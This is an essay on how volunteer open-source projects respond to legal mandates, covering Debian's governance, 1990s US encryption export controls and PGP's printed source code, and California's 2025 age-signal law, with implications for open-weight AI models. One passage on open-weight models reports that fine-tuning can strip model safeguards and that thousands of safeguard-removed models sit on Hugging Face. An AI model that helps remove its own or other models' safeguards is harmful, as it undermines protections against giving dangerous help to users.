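# How open-source communities respond to legal mandates, and what this predicts for open-weight AI models

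## How volunteer software projects work and what a legal mandate demands of them

Open-source software is software whose code anyone may read, run, change and share. Companies write much of it, but so do volunteers, who coordinate over the internet in projects that often have no office, payroll or company registration. Governments have restricted the export of encryption, required services to check their users' ages, banned some kinds of content and prohibited trade with sanctioned countries, and such rules can apply to volunteers' code as well as companies'. Over about three decades, volunteers' responses have ranged from quiet compliance to moving abroad. AI developers who publish their models for download now face rules of their own. The history of open-source software may show how these developers, and the people who copy and alter their models, will respond when a government orders them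 to do something they don't want to do.

A *mandate* here is any legal rule that orders someone to do something or to stop doing it, with a penalty for disobeying. Mandates fit volunteer projects poorly, and the easiest way to see why is to follow one program through one project.

### From the author to the user

Suppose a student in Lisbon writes a program that sorts photographs. She puts the source code, the text that programmers read and edit, on GitHub, a code-hosting site. She earns nothing from the program, employs nobody and doesn't know who uses it. GitHub, by contrast, belongs to Microsoft, and she needed an account to upload anything. She is *upstream* of anyone who takes her program, changes it and passes it on, and they are *downstream* of her. Debian is downstream of many projects. It is a *distribution*, a complete operating system that volunteers assemble from other projects'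 software.

A Debian developer likes the program and turns it into a package, which means adding instructions for building and installing it and perhaps fixing a bug or two. Debian's members promise to report such fixes upstream. The developer is a volunteer. Debian's constitution describes the project as an association of individuals and says that nobody has to do any work for it (Debian, 2022). A developer may leave even an assigned task undone, so long as they do not actively work against decisions properly made. The Project Leader, whom the developers elect for a year, appoints delegates but cannot overrule their decisions, though the developers can do so by a vote. A developer proposes a motion, up to five others sponsor it, and the voting normally lasts two weeks. The quorum is one and a half times the square root of the membership, so about 47 people in a project of a thousand. If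 an official wrote to the Project Leader demanding a new feature, the Leader could ask for it, look for a willing delegate or call a vote, but could not make any particular developer write it.

Debian also has no bank account from which a fine could be collected. In most countries it cannot hold money or property directly, so other organisations hold them in trust. Debian lists three for donors: Software in the Public Interest (SPI) in the United States, Debian France, and debian.ch in Switzerland. SPI has been a New York corporation since 1997 (*"Software in the Public Interest" Is now incorporated*, 1997) and owns the Debian trademark. *How the Debian project organises itself* (Wise, 2017) explains that these organisations also sign agreements when Debian needs a legal entity, and that some have paid staff while others run on volunteers. They have no say over Debian's technical decisions,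 though, and developers do not become their agents or employees merely by being developers. Each developer acts on their own behalf. That arrangement probably helps to protect SPI from liability for what developers do, but it protects the developers much less, because there is no company for a prosecutor to pursue instead of them.

Once the package is ready, larger institutions help deliver it to users. According to *Debian Mirrors Hierarchy* (2024), the master archive sits on a machine at Brown University in the United States, which passes new packages to three others: one at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, one at the firm Conova in Austria, and one in the United States, apparently at Oregon State University. At least 45 *mirrors*, servers that keep unchanged copies of the files, receive updates from those three. Other mirrors copy from mirrors, in chains up to six tiers deep.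 The blogger who worked this out gets his updates in India through two American machines, one in Taiwan and one at an Indian college. Two American companies, Fastly and Amazon, also donate content delivery networks, which speed up downloads by keeping copies close to users.

Hundreds of mirror servers carry the same Debian content. Most of their operators are organisations that run a mirror for their own benefit, not on Debian's orders. They want faster access for themselves or their customers, as Wise notes, or want to use less outside bandwidth. An operator who wants to be on the official list fills in a web form at Debian.

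A user in Toronto can install the photograph program by typing one command, without paying or registering with anyone. She created her user account herself, and it exists only on her own computer. The server that sends the file receives her network address and little else.

| Who | Money | Legal seat | Staff | User accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream author | Usually none | None, only a home country | None | None |
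| Code-hosting site | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for programmers who upload |
| Debian project | Only what others hold for it | None | Volunteers | For contributors, not for users |
| SPI, Debian France, debian.ch | Donations held in trust | United States, France, Switzerland | Varies | None |
| Universities and firms hosting mirrors | Yes | Yes | Yes | None needed to download |
| Content delivery networks | Yes | Yes | Yes | None needed to download |

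So the people who decide what goes into the software have almost none of the things a regulator usually uses as leverage, while the organisations that have them mostly just store and move files.

### What the licence permits

Under copyright law, nobody may copy or alter the student's program without her permission. With an open-source licence, she gives everyone that permission in advance. The usual standard for such licences is the Open Source Definition. It began as Debian's guidelines, which Bruce Perens drafted and the other developers revised by email in June 1997. Perens later removed the references to Debian to create the general definition. A licence that meets it must let anyone give away or sell copies within a larger collection, must cover the source code, and must allow modified versions. Each new recipient gets these rights automatically, without signing anything.

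Two of the ten clauses matter a great deal for mandates. One says a licence may not discriminate against any person or group, and the other says it may not restrict anyone from using the program in a particular field of endeavour. Debian (2022) includes both rules, in the same words, in the guidelines attached to its Social Contract. Changing that document takes a three-to-one majority of the developers who vote. Debian keeps software whose licence fails the guidelines in a separate "non-free" area and does not count it as part of the system.

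Open-source licences must treat all users and uses alike, for reasons that are partly practical. *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (Open Source Initiative, 2006) says that the process benefits from the widest range of contributors, and that bans on business use would drive commercial users away. *Analysis of the Open Source Definition* (Perens, 1999) gives a better argument, based on experience. The University of California at Berkeley once released an electronics design program under a licence that barred the South African police from using it. After apartheid ended, the clause no longer had a purpose, but people who had built on that version still had to include it in their own licences. A licence term applies to all software derived from the code and can't easily be withdrawn. Perens also thought that political disputes belonged in Congress, and that a program must be equally usable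 by an abortion clinic and an anti-abortion group.

He did not think this put software outside the law. He told authors who feared criminal uses of their code that criminal law already covers those uses, whatever the licence contains. The Open Source Initiative takes the same position on export controls. A licence may include a warning that the controls exist and a reminder to obey them, but it may not make obedience a condition of the licence. Users are still bound by the law, but authors do not have to enforce it through their licences.

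These rules govern what a licence may contain. They do not oblige anyone to run a server or send a file to everyone who asks. Debian could block downloads from a whole country without changing any licence, but it could not stop somebody else from lawfully copying the same files and offering them there.

### The parts of a mandate

A legal mandate sets out who must comply (the *addressee*), what they must do, where the rule applies, the penalty for breaking it and who enforces it. Legislators tend to write all five with a company in mind.

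Statutes usually assign duties to a role, such as "provider" or "operator". Apple writes the operating system, runs the app store and keeps the customer accounts, so it hardly matters which role the statute names. But the student wrote the photograph program, a volunteer packaged it, Brown University stored it and a mirror delivered it. Depending on how broadly the statute defines the role, it could cover all of them or none of them.

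Legal duties differ in how much they assume a project already has. If the law demands a change to the code, a willing volunteer can make it on a free evening. Duties to know something about users are much harder to meet, because they assume a relationship between the project and its users that does not exist. California's age-signal law, as CalMatters (2026) summarises it, requires operating-system providers to ask for the user's age or birth date at account setup, but Debian does not see account setup on a Debian machine. Duties to file reports or keep a complaints desk open require somebody whose job it is to do so.

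Laws commonly apply either to people and organizations based in a country or to anyone who supplies people there. The second approach suits a firm that has its customers' billing addresses and can decide not to sell in France. It suits a volunteer project like Debian less well, because someone in India could set up a mirror of Debian's software without anyone at Debian deciding to enter the Indian market.

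Legal penalties can be too weak or too harsh for volunteer projects. A fine set as a share of turnover, one of the measures in the EU AI Act, is zero for a project with no turnover. A fixed fine for each affected user could ruin a volunteer, who has no way to count users or pay the fine. Exclusion from the market frightens companies but has little effect on a project when anyone may copy its product from elsewhere.

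An enforcer, who may be a regulator, a prosecutor or a private plaintiff, needs someone to contact and something to seize. For Debian, the target could be SPI, a university or firm that hosts the files, or an individual developer within the enforcer's jurisdiction. A *point of control* is an identifiable party through which an enforcer can impose a rule on many others. The master archive's host is an obvious candidate because every package passes through it, whereas any single mirror is one of hundreds.

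### The ways of responding

Projects that meet a mandate have six broad options, and they often combine them.

- Relocation: the project moves people, servers or its legal seat out of the jurisdiction. When it picks the new country for its laws, this is *jurisdiction shopping*.
- Minimal compliance: the project does the least that a defensible reading of the law requires.
- Fork: someone starts a separately maintained copy that departs from the original. People who dislike how a project complied can copy it and take the compliance out, and the licence entitles them to the copy.
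- Refusal: the project goes on distributing in the jurisdiction and declines to do what the law orders.
- Withdrawal: the project stops serving the jurisdiction, by blocking its network addresses or through licence terms, so that the law no longer applies to it.
- Legal change: developers and their allies get a court to strike the rule down or legislators to amend it. An amendment may add an *exemption*, a clause that takes open-source software or its distributors out of scope, like the one that CyberInsider (2026) describes in the revision of California's age-signal law.

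Refusal and withdrawal are easy to confuse because both may come with the same indignant announcement. They differ in whether the project still supplies people in the jurisdiction. A project that still supplies them without doing what the law requires is refusing, and it is in breach if the law covers it. If it has stopped supplying them, it has withdrawn, and a law that binds only those who supply the territory no longer applies to it. A law that binds residents still applies to a developer who lives there, even if the project blocks downloads. A project that posts a notice asking residents to stay away is still distributing there if its server sends them files and its licence permits them to use the program.

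Even if Debian sincerely tried to withdraw from a country by closing its own servers to it, independent mirrors inside the country could continue distributing the software. Their operators would then be the distributors, and the law might apply to them. Withdrawing through licence terms would be a greater sacrifice, because a licence that excludes a country's residents discriminates against a group of persons and so is not open source under the accepted definition.

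### Open-weight models

An AI language model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, its parameters or *weights*, which the developer produces by training the model on huge amounts of text. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, contrasts such models, among them Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and Zhipu's GLM, with closed ones like Claude and GPT, which people can use only through an interface that the developer controls. A fully open-source model would also include the training data and code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition calls for. But people need only the weights for *fine-tuning*, further training on new data to change how the model behaves. Fine-tuning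 can adapt a model to legal work or to Welsh, and it can also remove the *safeguards*, the training or filters meant to stop the model from giving harmful help. Developers and fine-tuners post their results on a *model hub*, a website that hosts weights for download. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, found thousands of versions of advanced models with the safeguards deliberately removed on Hugging Face, the best-known hub. The chain looks much like Debian's, with a developer upstream, a host in the middle and modifiers downstream, except that the upstream developer is usually a wealthy company.

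The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first matched the open model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and the figure grows daily until someone releases a better open model. The measure leaves out models that laboratories have built but not released, so the true lag is probably longer. The gap looks wider in hacking ability. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026), published by Epoch AI in October, before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, found that the top open model, GLM-5.3, matched the level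 closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, had earlier found a lag of four to seven months for two slightly older open models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. If lags of this size persist, a legislator who regulates only closed models can expect unregulated open models with much the same abilities within about half a year.

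## Moving development and servers to another country

A project can move different parts of its operation abroad, and its choice determines who is still exposed to the old law. Moving the servers changes who hosts the files but leaves every contributor at home. A project can also give the sensitive work to contributors who live abroad, re-register its legal seat if it has one, or move only the forbidden component, as Debian did with its encryption software in the 1990s. Very few programmers emigrated to escape American encryption law. Projects mostly found people who already lived in countries with more permissive laws and kept everyone else from working on the encryption code.

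### What American law counted as an export

Encryption software scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of the 1990s the United States classed it as a munition, and anyone exporting it needed a licence from the State Department. The Department of State's *Amendment to the International Traffic In Arms Regulations* (1996) transferred all but military encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department on 30 December 1996, and Commerce issued its own controls the same day. According to the National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), export controls on encryption were meant to delay the spread of strong encryption, which made foreign intelligence-gathering harder, and to let the government monitor and influence what companies were developing.

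Each extra bit in a key doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. The government readily let companies export mass-market programs with 40-bit keys, which have about 1.1 trillion possible values. In January 1996 a student at MIT found such a key in eight days, using one $83,000 graphics computer that could have tried every possible key in 15 days. A 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as much work to find. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, companies could export 56-bit products from 1997 if they promised to develop versions that let officials recover the encrypted data, but the government backed away from that condition in 1998.

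None of this helped open-source projects. Hecker (2000), in *Overview of U.S. Encryption Export Regulations (1999)*, points out that the exceptions covered only compiled programs, since anyone who has the source code can edit the key length. A project needed a licence to send encryption source code electronically to any country except Canada, and the government almost never granted one.

The Commerce Department's rule, *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (Bureau of Export Administration, 1996), also defined exporting broadly. Putting encryption software on a website counted as export unless the site took precautions, such as checking that every computer requesting it was in the United States and making every recipient acknowledge the controls. The rule restricted Americans from giving technical help to foreigners who were developing encryption. Foreign software that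 contained any American code, however little, needed an American licence too. Hecker adds that a program with no encryption in it was also controlled if it had a socket designed for an encryption library, so developers couldn't avoid the controls by shipping the program from California and letting users plug in a library written in Finland.

Anyone could still bring encryption into the United States or send its source code out on paper. The bureau knew that code could leave on paper, and it reserved the right to control printed code that a scanner could read.

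### PGP on the network and on paper

Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote PGP (Pretty Good Privacy) to encrypt email. He gave it away in June 1991, while the Senate was considering a resolution that makers of communications equipment should give the government access to messages. He published it in the United States, but copies soon spread around the world. Zimmermann told a federal court in *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann* that the Customs Service investigated him for three years over PGP's spread abroad, and that its officers questioned him at Dulles airport in November 1994 without a lawyer present.

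PGP's later development drew heavily on programmers abroad, but at least one contributor lived in the United States. Zimmermann (1995), in *Author's preface to the book*, thanks Peter Gutmann in New Zealand and Branko Lankester in the Netherlands. A footnote he added later also names Hal Finney, whom he had left out because Finney lived in the United States, where prosecutors could easily reach him.

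In January 1996 the government closed the case without charging anyone or giving a reason. *News Release* (Dubois, 1996), by Zimmermann's lawyer, suggested that the government might not have wanted to risk a court finding that posting a program on an American site was not an export. Dubois also warned that exporting encryption was still illegal, and the prosecutor cautioned people against concluding that the internet was "now free for export", according to *Zimmermann case is dropped* (McCullagh, 1996). At the end of that year the Commerce Department's new definition of export settled, at least on paper, whether posting counted as one.

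By then Zimmermann had tried a route that was easier to defend. An engineer named Phil Karn had gotten the State Department's permission to export a cryptography textbook with source code in an appendix. He then asked to export the same code on a floppy disk, and the department refused. Zimmermann (2023) calls this a trap, because the department now had to defend the distinction in court. In 1995 MIT Press published the complete source code of PGP as a $55 book, in a font that scanners could read, and asked the State Department to confirm that the book was exempt. The department never answered, and Zimmermann says the press began shipping copies to its overseas resellers without waiting.

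In September 1995 Hortmann, a mathematician at the University of Bremen, announced that his students had scanned the book of PGP source code (*new source of PGP sourcecode*, 1995). People in Germany could already get PGP, but it was awkward to produce a version with a lawful history, so he kept the page images, raw text and correction scripts to prove that his code came from the book and "not from an illegal ftp" (an unlawful download). He was still trying to find out whether German law allowed him to publish the code.

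Zimmermann's new company, PGP Inc., repeated the exercise on a larger scale in 1997, publishing version 5.0 in twelve volumes. Hoffman, who worked there, says in *The History of Code is Free Speech* (2020) that he packed a set into a FedEx box and gave it to an activist, who sent it abroad. The Commerce Department summoned the company's lawyer within days, but two weeks later an official told the lawyer that selling a book was legal. Hoffman also credits the episode with getting encryption removed from the munitions list, but that had already happened in December 1996.

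Turning the books back into software was tedious because scanners misread characters and a dictionary can't correct source code as it can English prose. A Norwegian activist, Ståle Schumacher, ran the project, and *New PGP signatures* (Green, 1997) relayed its appeal for volunteers outside the United States, who would get 100 pages each. About 80 people proofread the text, according to *Text Formatting in Literary Works* (Antonomasia, 1997). Zimmermann estimates that the work took around 1,000 hours, or about 12 hours per person, and says that better tools later cut it to 30 hours in total. The code was on a University of Oslo website by mid-August, according to Cipher's *PGP 5.0 Source Code Exported*, about two months after publication.

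The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned* reported that the American version of PGP was already on a server in the Netherlands before the scanners finished, presumably after someone had exported it illegally. Muffett, in *The PGPi scanning project*, holds that worldwide access to strong encryption would not be where it is today without the 1997 book. That is hard to reconcile with the Dutch copy, which anyone abroad who merely wanted PGP could get at once. The book served people who also needed to show that they had broken no law, but using it meant a two-month delay.

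### OpenBSD and FreeS/WAN choose their programmers

OpenBSD, a free operating system, had an easier start because its founder, Theo de Raadt, lived in Calgary, Canada. OpenBSD's *Cryptography* page says the project shipped encryption "because we can", since Canada did not significantly restrict its export and explicitly allowed the export of freely available software. In 1997 OpenBSD became the first operating system to include IPsec, a standard for encrypting internet traffic. NetBSD, from which OpenBSD had forked, kept some of its encryption code in a separate domestic portion that nobody could legally export from the United States or Canada.

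People disagreed about whether this was jurisdiction shopping. Losh (1997), in *security in the free world*, had heard that export law was a big reason for the Canadian base. Julian Assange, later the founder of WikiLeaks, thought de Raadt simply had a comfortable life in Calgary. Assange may well have been right about why the project began there. But the project deliberately chose who could write its encryption code, and that choice mattered more than where its server was.

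American export rules still applied to American code after it moved to a foreign server. In 1999 a NetBSD supporter proposed that Americans upload strong encryption to a Canadian server, from which anyone in the world could download it. Bertrand (1999), in *Free Canadian hosting of NetBSD International with strong crypto*, replied that the exception for Canada held only if nobody re-exported the material, and that OpenBSD avoided the problem because none of its encryption code was written in the United States. Losh believed that free software could leave Canada without a licence. That may have been correct under Canadian law, but the American restriction still applied.

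OpenBSD therefore advertised for non-American cryptographers, and Keromytis (1999), in *Cryptography in OpenBSD*, stated that everyone doing cryptographic work for the project did it outside countries whose laws restricted it. Mirrors were also a concern. A notice quoted by Johnson (1996) in *unusual startup messages* told people outside North America not to download the encryption files from mirrors in the United States, because that would be an American export even though the files had come from Canada.

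Outsiders questioned the code's origin. Sampson (1996), in *Two Copies of Libcrypt?*, suspected that it came from the United States, though he said he hadn't looked into it lately. When Assange praised developers at the US Naval Research Laboratory for writing encryption code for OpenBSD, Hornstein (1999), who worked at the laboratory, objected in *Releases* that he had searched the source and found some of the laboratory's code for handling IPsec policy, but no cryptography. His search offers some reassurance about one group of contributors, but nobody seems to have audited the rest.

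FreeS/WAN, a project to bring IPsec to Linux, had a stricter policy. Most of its development took place in Canada, and its *Cryptography Export Restrictions* page explains that it could not accept code from any US citizen or resident, "not even small bug fixes". The American rules applied to citizens even when they were abroad. The policy also covered patches from the project's founder, John Gilmore, who was American. Americans could still report bugs on the public mailing list, which the project considered protected speech, but it discouraged them from writing to developers privately in case the government called that technical assistance.

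In January 2000 the US government began to allow exports of open-source encryption to most countries if the publisher notified it. Gilmore (2000), in *current IPSEC/SKIP implementations?*, said he would keep FreeS/WAN's old policy for at least a few months, and it was still in force nearly two years later. The best reason for caution came from one of the project's supporters. Spencer (2000), in *Crypto*, argued that an official could easily reverse the new rule, whereas FreeS/WAN would find it almost impossible to prove it had removed all American contributions once they were mixed into its code. Gilmore (2001), in *FreeSWAN & US export controls*, added that no court had set a binding precedent.

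The policy lost the project support. The anonymous critic Gilmore was answering had said that the Linux kernel's developers were now willing to include encryption and that the ban on Americans was holding it up. On a Debian list, Hasler (2003), in *what happened to freeswan?*, wrote that the ban, if real, was reason enough never to use the software. Linux got IPsec in its kernel around that time, but from other programmers. FreeS/WAN ended in 2004, and its code survived in successors such as Openswan, which Packt's *using openswan* describes as largely based on it. The ban was probably not the only cause, as Gilmore had ambitious technical plans that the kernel's developers did not necessarily share. Still, the feared reversal never came, and FreeS/WAN had kept turning away contributors from the country with perhaps the most to offer.

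### Debian's second archive

Debian kept its main archive in the United States and put encryption software in a separate archive, called non-US, on a server abroad. It did not move or screen its developers. *Exploring Cryptographic Software in Debian's Main Archive* (Thomsen, 2001) gives the fullest account. It is a legal opinion by Thomsen, who had advised PGP Inc. on its book, and it answers questions from the Debian developer Sam Hartman.

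Because the archive was split, Debian had to maintain a parallel set of servers, and its developers had to upload encryption packages separately. Most American mirrors carried only the main archive. Hartman wrote that a single archive would allow a single set of CDs with encryption built in and simplify things for users and CD sellers. He also wanted to use encryption to improve the security of the rest of the system, but worried that Debian might have to remove it all if the law tightened.

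Whether non-US was a way of obeying American law or of evading it depends on whose conduct is at issue. Hartman admitted that Debian did nothing to help American developers follow the export rules when they uploaded to the foreign server, and nothing to stop them uploading. Thomsen replied that people in the United States who post to a foreign site remain under American law, even when they act as individuals. Under the rules in force from the end of 1996 until January 2000, the position was roughly this:

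| What somebody did | Position under American export rules |
|---|---|
| A developer in Germany uploaded encryption code written in Germany | Not an American export |
| A developer in Boston uploaded encryption code | An export, illegal without a licence |
| A developer in Germany packaged a program containing American encryption code | Still American code, so sending it to a third country needed a licence |
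| An American mirror copied non-US and served it to anyone | An export, unless the mirror took the required precautions |
| A user in Boston downloaded from the foreign server | An import, which was legal |

The non-US archive itself is better described as compliance, because Debian avoided serving encryption software from its American machines, as the law required. Whatever the status of each upload, the archive frustrated the purpose of the rules by giving strong encryption to anyone in the world. But a German company selling its own encryption did so just as much, and American law did not cover encryption that foreigners had written abroad. An American who used the archive to publish code without a licence was evading the law, and Debian's lack of checks made that easy. Thomsen told the project that it had no duty to inform others of their legal obligations, though he suggested warning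 Americans anyway. No count exists of how many Americans uploaded code, so it is not known how much of the archive was uploaded legally.

Debian began moving encryption into its main archive in 2002, relying on the new rule.

### Weak versions for everyone else

Moving abroad made strong encryption available to people who looked for it, but most people use whatever software comes with their computer, and at the time that usually came from an American company. The National Research Council concluded in 1996 that export controls had noticeably slowed the use of encryption worldwide. American products accounted for a large share of the market, and few foreign firms offered general-purpose software with encryption built in. The council also noted that hardly anyone used encryption in the United States either, where the controls did not apply, so lack of interest probably explained part of the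 low use abroad.

The controls weakened identity checking as well as secrecy. Kerberos, a free system from MIT, used encryption mainly to check users' identities. Products that used it only for that purpose could qualify for lighter treatment, but Kerberos could also encrypt messages. To be safe, most sites that distributed Kerberos removed all the cryptographic code, which left it unable to check identities. As far as the council knew, nobody had obtained a formal government decision on whether a version that only checked identities would qualify.

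Some of the damage outlasted the rules. Browser makers had supported deliberately weak "export" ciphers so that a single protocol could serve American and foreign users. Will Price, an architect of PGP's products, accepted that TLS 1.0, the 1999 standard for secure web connections, had these ciphers because its predecessor did, but he urged designers not to include weak ciphers in new specifications. In 2015, fifteen years after the law stopped requiring export ciphers, researchers found that many websites still accepted them and that an attacker could trick some browsers into using them.

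### When moving was enough

Relocation worked for encryption largely because the law restricted exports. Someone in Boston could legally use a Canadian program, so developing it in Canada solved the problem for a project's American users as well as for the project itself. In video software, by comparison, companies hold American patents on formats such as H.264, and a 1998 American law prohibits distributing tools that break the copy protection on DVDs. Fedora, whose main sponsor is the American company Red Hat, leaves such software out. Volunteers supply much of it through a separate repository, RPM Fusion, and VideoLAN, the French organisation behind the VLC media player, distributes a DVD-decryption library from France.

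These arrangements resemble Debian's non-US archive, but they protect users less. A patent covers using an invention as well as selling it, and the 1998 law also prohibits users from breaking copy protection themselves. An American who installs the French library may therefore be breaking the law at home, even if its distributor is safe. Rights holders have little reason to pursue individual viewers, so the repositories survive as much through weak enforcement as through foreign law.

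The host country also had to keep allowing encryption exports. FreeS/WAN relied on a clause in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among 33 countries, that exempted software in the public domain. The project believed that this covered free software and understood that Canada agreed. In early 1998 the Canadian government asked for comments on its encryption policy, and *OpenBSD possibly affected by Canadian Export Laws* (1998) circulated as a warning. Canada continued to allow the exports, but OpenBSD and FreeS/WAN depended heavily on a decision they had little influence over.

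Incorporating an organisation in another country does little to protect contributors who stay behind. The RISC-V Foundation, which maintains an open standard for designing processors, announced in November 2019 that it would leave the United States, and it finished incorporating in Switzerland in March 2020. It said its members were worried about geopolitical disruption, and it was not reacting to any one country or event. No law had yet restricted its work. The move may have reassured Chinese and European members that the US government could not easily take control of the organisation. But American companies and engineers who contribute to the standard are still subject to American law, and in 2023 members of Congress were urging the government to restrict their participation.

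Finally, the files were small. FreeS/WAN asked users to download the code and, where their own law allowed, offer copies from their own countries, so that development could continue elsewhere if Canada changed its policy. Hortmann's students could store images of every page of the PGP book in about 150 megabytes. Even the much larger PGP 5.0 was shipped abroad in a FedEx box as printed code, and 80 people proofread it to turn it back into working software. People could not feasibly proofread the billions of numbers in a large AI model.

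## Complying as little as possible, and forking to undo it

California's Digital Age Assurance Act, often called AB 1043, regulates what an operating system does for children in California, wherever its programmers live. A project therefore can't escape it by having Canadians write the code, as it could with American encryption rules. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the act on 13 October 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large technology companies supported it, according to *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety*, a guide by the law firm Kelley Drye. In August 2026 the legislature voted to exempt open-source operating systems, as Linuxiac's *California's Age Verification Bill Passes with Linux Exemption Intact* reported. But in spring 2026 Linux developers still had to plan for the act as signed. Some looked for the least they could do to comply, and others copied the code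 to remove the compliance features.

### The act as signed

The act puts its main duties on the "operating system provider", meaning a person or entity that "develops, licenses, or controls" the operating system on a computer, phone or other general-purpose device. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1856* (2026), an analysis written for legislators, explains how the scheme should work. During account setup, the provider must ask for the main user's age or birth date. The person answering should be an adult, normally a parent setting up a child's device. The operating system uses the answer to place the user in one of four age brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over.

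App developers must request the age bracket when someone downloads and launches their app, and the operating system must send it without unnecessary information. The law then treats the developer as knowing the user's age range, so the developer can't claim ignorance under other laws that protect children of that age.

Nobody checks the birth date given. The committee acknowledged that a child can easily lie about it but thought the alternatives were worse. Checking documents would mean sending identity papers to possibly dozens of platforms. Estimating age from faces or behaviour requires a lot of personal data and works badly near the age limits, where accuracy matters most.

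The state's Attorney General can seek up to $2,500 for each affected child if a violation is negligent and up to $7,500 if it is intentional. If a class of 30 children used a system that lacked the age question, its provider could face a penalty of up to $75,000 for negligence or $225,000 for an intentional violation. Providers who make a good-faith effort to comply are not liable for wrong age signals or for what app developers do with the signals.

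### Who would be Debian's provider

The definition's three verbs (develop, license and control) apply to different people in Debian's case. Volunteers develop the system, and upstream authors license most of its programs. It is hard to name anyone who controls it, since even the Project Leader can't give developers orders. Debian's package archive also seems to fit the act's definition of a "covered application store", which includes any public website or service that distributes other developers' applications.

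Debian's leader, Andreas Tille, told members that the situation was unclear and that SPI, the American non-profit that holds Debian's trademark, was seeking legal guidance (quoted in GamingOnLinux, 2026). He also mentioned a Brazilian law, already in force, that early readings suggested might cover package management tools. According to Statement's *The Linux community clashes with new state rules*, many members thought the California act was irrelevant to Debian because the project was not a provider and had no legal personality, so nobody could hold it liable.

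The argument about legal personality is weaker than it sounds, because the definition covers persons as well as entities, and a Debian developer is a person who develops an operating system. But an Attorney General would struggle to show that one packager among hundreds was responsible for a missing age question, and companies that sell Linux or computers running it would be much easier targets. According to a daily.dev summary of the discussion at Debian, any duties would likely fall on such commercial redistributors, and Debian would accept optional contributions that helped them comply. So even if the law didn't apply to Debian, code written to satisfy it could still end up in Debian.

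### Asking a question and storing the answer

The most detailed plan came from Aaron Rainbolt, a member of Ubuntu's community council who also works on the Debian-based distributions Kicksecure and Whonix. *On the unfortunate need for an "age verification" API for legal compliance* (Rainbolt, 2026) proposed a standard interface through which applications could request a user's age bracket from the operating system. The exchange would happen entirely on the user's computer. A program with administrator rights would accept an age or birth date and return the bracket as a number from 1 to 4, or an error if nobody had entered an age. Ordinary accounts could request only their own bracket.

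One reader asked why an ordinary file wouldn't work. Rainbolt replied that a browser running in a sandbox, which restricts its access to the rest of the system, couldn't read the file. A file would also make it hard to move children into the next bracket automatically without showing their birth dates to every application. Kicksecure planned to store just the bracket anyway, and to make users change it themselves when they got older.

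He considered making applications get permission before they could learn a user's age bracket, but decided this was difficult to build and that privacy-conscious users "can simply lie about their age". He also left the wording and design of the age question to each distribution. Nobody knew how the act applied to servers or virtual machines. The act also defined a "user" as a child, so nobody knew whether it applied at all when the main user was an adult.

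Rainbolt's design also allowed for old software. Volunteers and companies will support Debian 12 until 2033, and he didn't know whether Debian's developers would care enough about California to add a new feature to that release. With a shared interface, Kicksecure could supply its own implementation and switch to a common one later.

Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, quickly distanced itself from the proposal. In *Ubuntu's response to California's Digital Age Assurance Act (AB 1043)*, it described the exchange as an informal conversation among community members. Its lawyers were reviewing the act, and it had no concrete plans for how, "or even whether", Ubuntu would change.

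Fedora's project leader, Jef Spaleta, described a similar scheme in *California Age Verification*, a discussion on Fedora's forum. Parents would choose an age bracket when they created a child's account on a family computer, and the system might need only an extra file and some changes to the account-creation tools. He warned that this was not a binding interpretation of the law. Later in March he suggested that distributions copy the age interface Apple had already built. Rudra (2026), in *Fedora Project Leader Suggests Linux Distros Could Adopt Apple's Age Verification API*, adds that GNOME, a widely used Linux desktop, already had parental controls, but they sorted applications by content rather than users by age. Spaleta thought the legislators had probably never heard of GNOME's controls.

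System76, a Colorado company that sells Linux computers and makes the Pop!_OS distribution, disliked the act but expected to obey it. Its chief executive, Carl Richell, argued in System76's March statement that children would get around the act by lying about their ages, reinstalling the system or running a second one in a virtual machine. Most of the company's employees had installed operating systems and created accounts before they turned 18. Still, he compared the requirement to accessibility and energy-saving rules, which System76 already added features to meet.

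Richell also worried that apps and websites would assume that anyone without an age signal was in the youngest bracket, leaving Linux users with a "nerfed internet". The committee's summary of the act contains no such rule, so he was predicting what cautious developers would do. If he was right, even a distribution beyond the Attorney General's reach would have a commercial reason to send the signal. System76 changed course once California and Colorado had moved to exempt open-source software, and Richell announced in the company's *Colorado and California Exempt Open Source from Age Attestation* that Pop!_OS would include no age attestation.

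### The birth date field in systemd

The change that caused the biggest fight was a small addition to systemd, the software that starts most Linux systems and manages their background services. On 5 March 2026 a contributor submitted code that added a birth date to systemd's user records, which already had room for a real name, email address and location. The contributor cited the laws in California, Colorado and Brazil in an explanation reproduced in *Alterscheck Teil..X*. Another project, xdg-desktop-portal, which passes requests from sandboxed applications to the rest of the system, was planning an age check and needed a source for the data. The field held a full date because a birth year alone could put a 17-year-old in the adult bracket.

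A systemd maintainer accepted the code on 18 March. Someone proposed removing it the next day, and the project locked the conversation and rejected the request within about seven minutes, according to controlplane-labs' *An Optional Field*. Lennart Poettering, who created systemd, said the field was optional and "not a policy engine, not an API for apps" (quoted in Rudra, 2026, *Systemd's New Feature Brings Age Verification Option to Linux*).

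That description is accurate. Only an administrator can set the date, and systemd stores it and can display it but doesn't otherwise use it. The manual page *homectl(1)* gives 1900 as the earliest permitted year and explains how to erase the entry. The homectl command works only for accounts whose home directories systemd manages, not the classic accounts that most Linux administrators create. A distribution that wanted to comply would still have to ask users for their ages and build the signal to applications.

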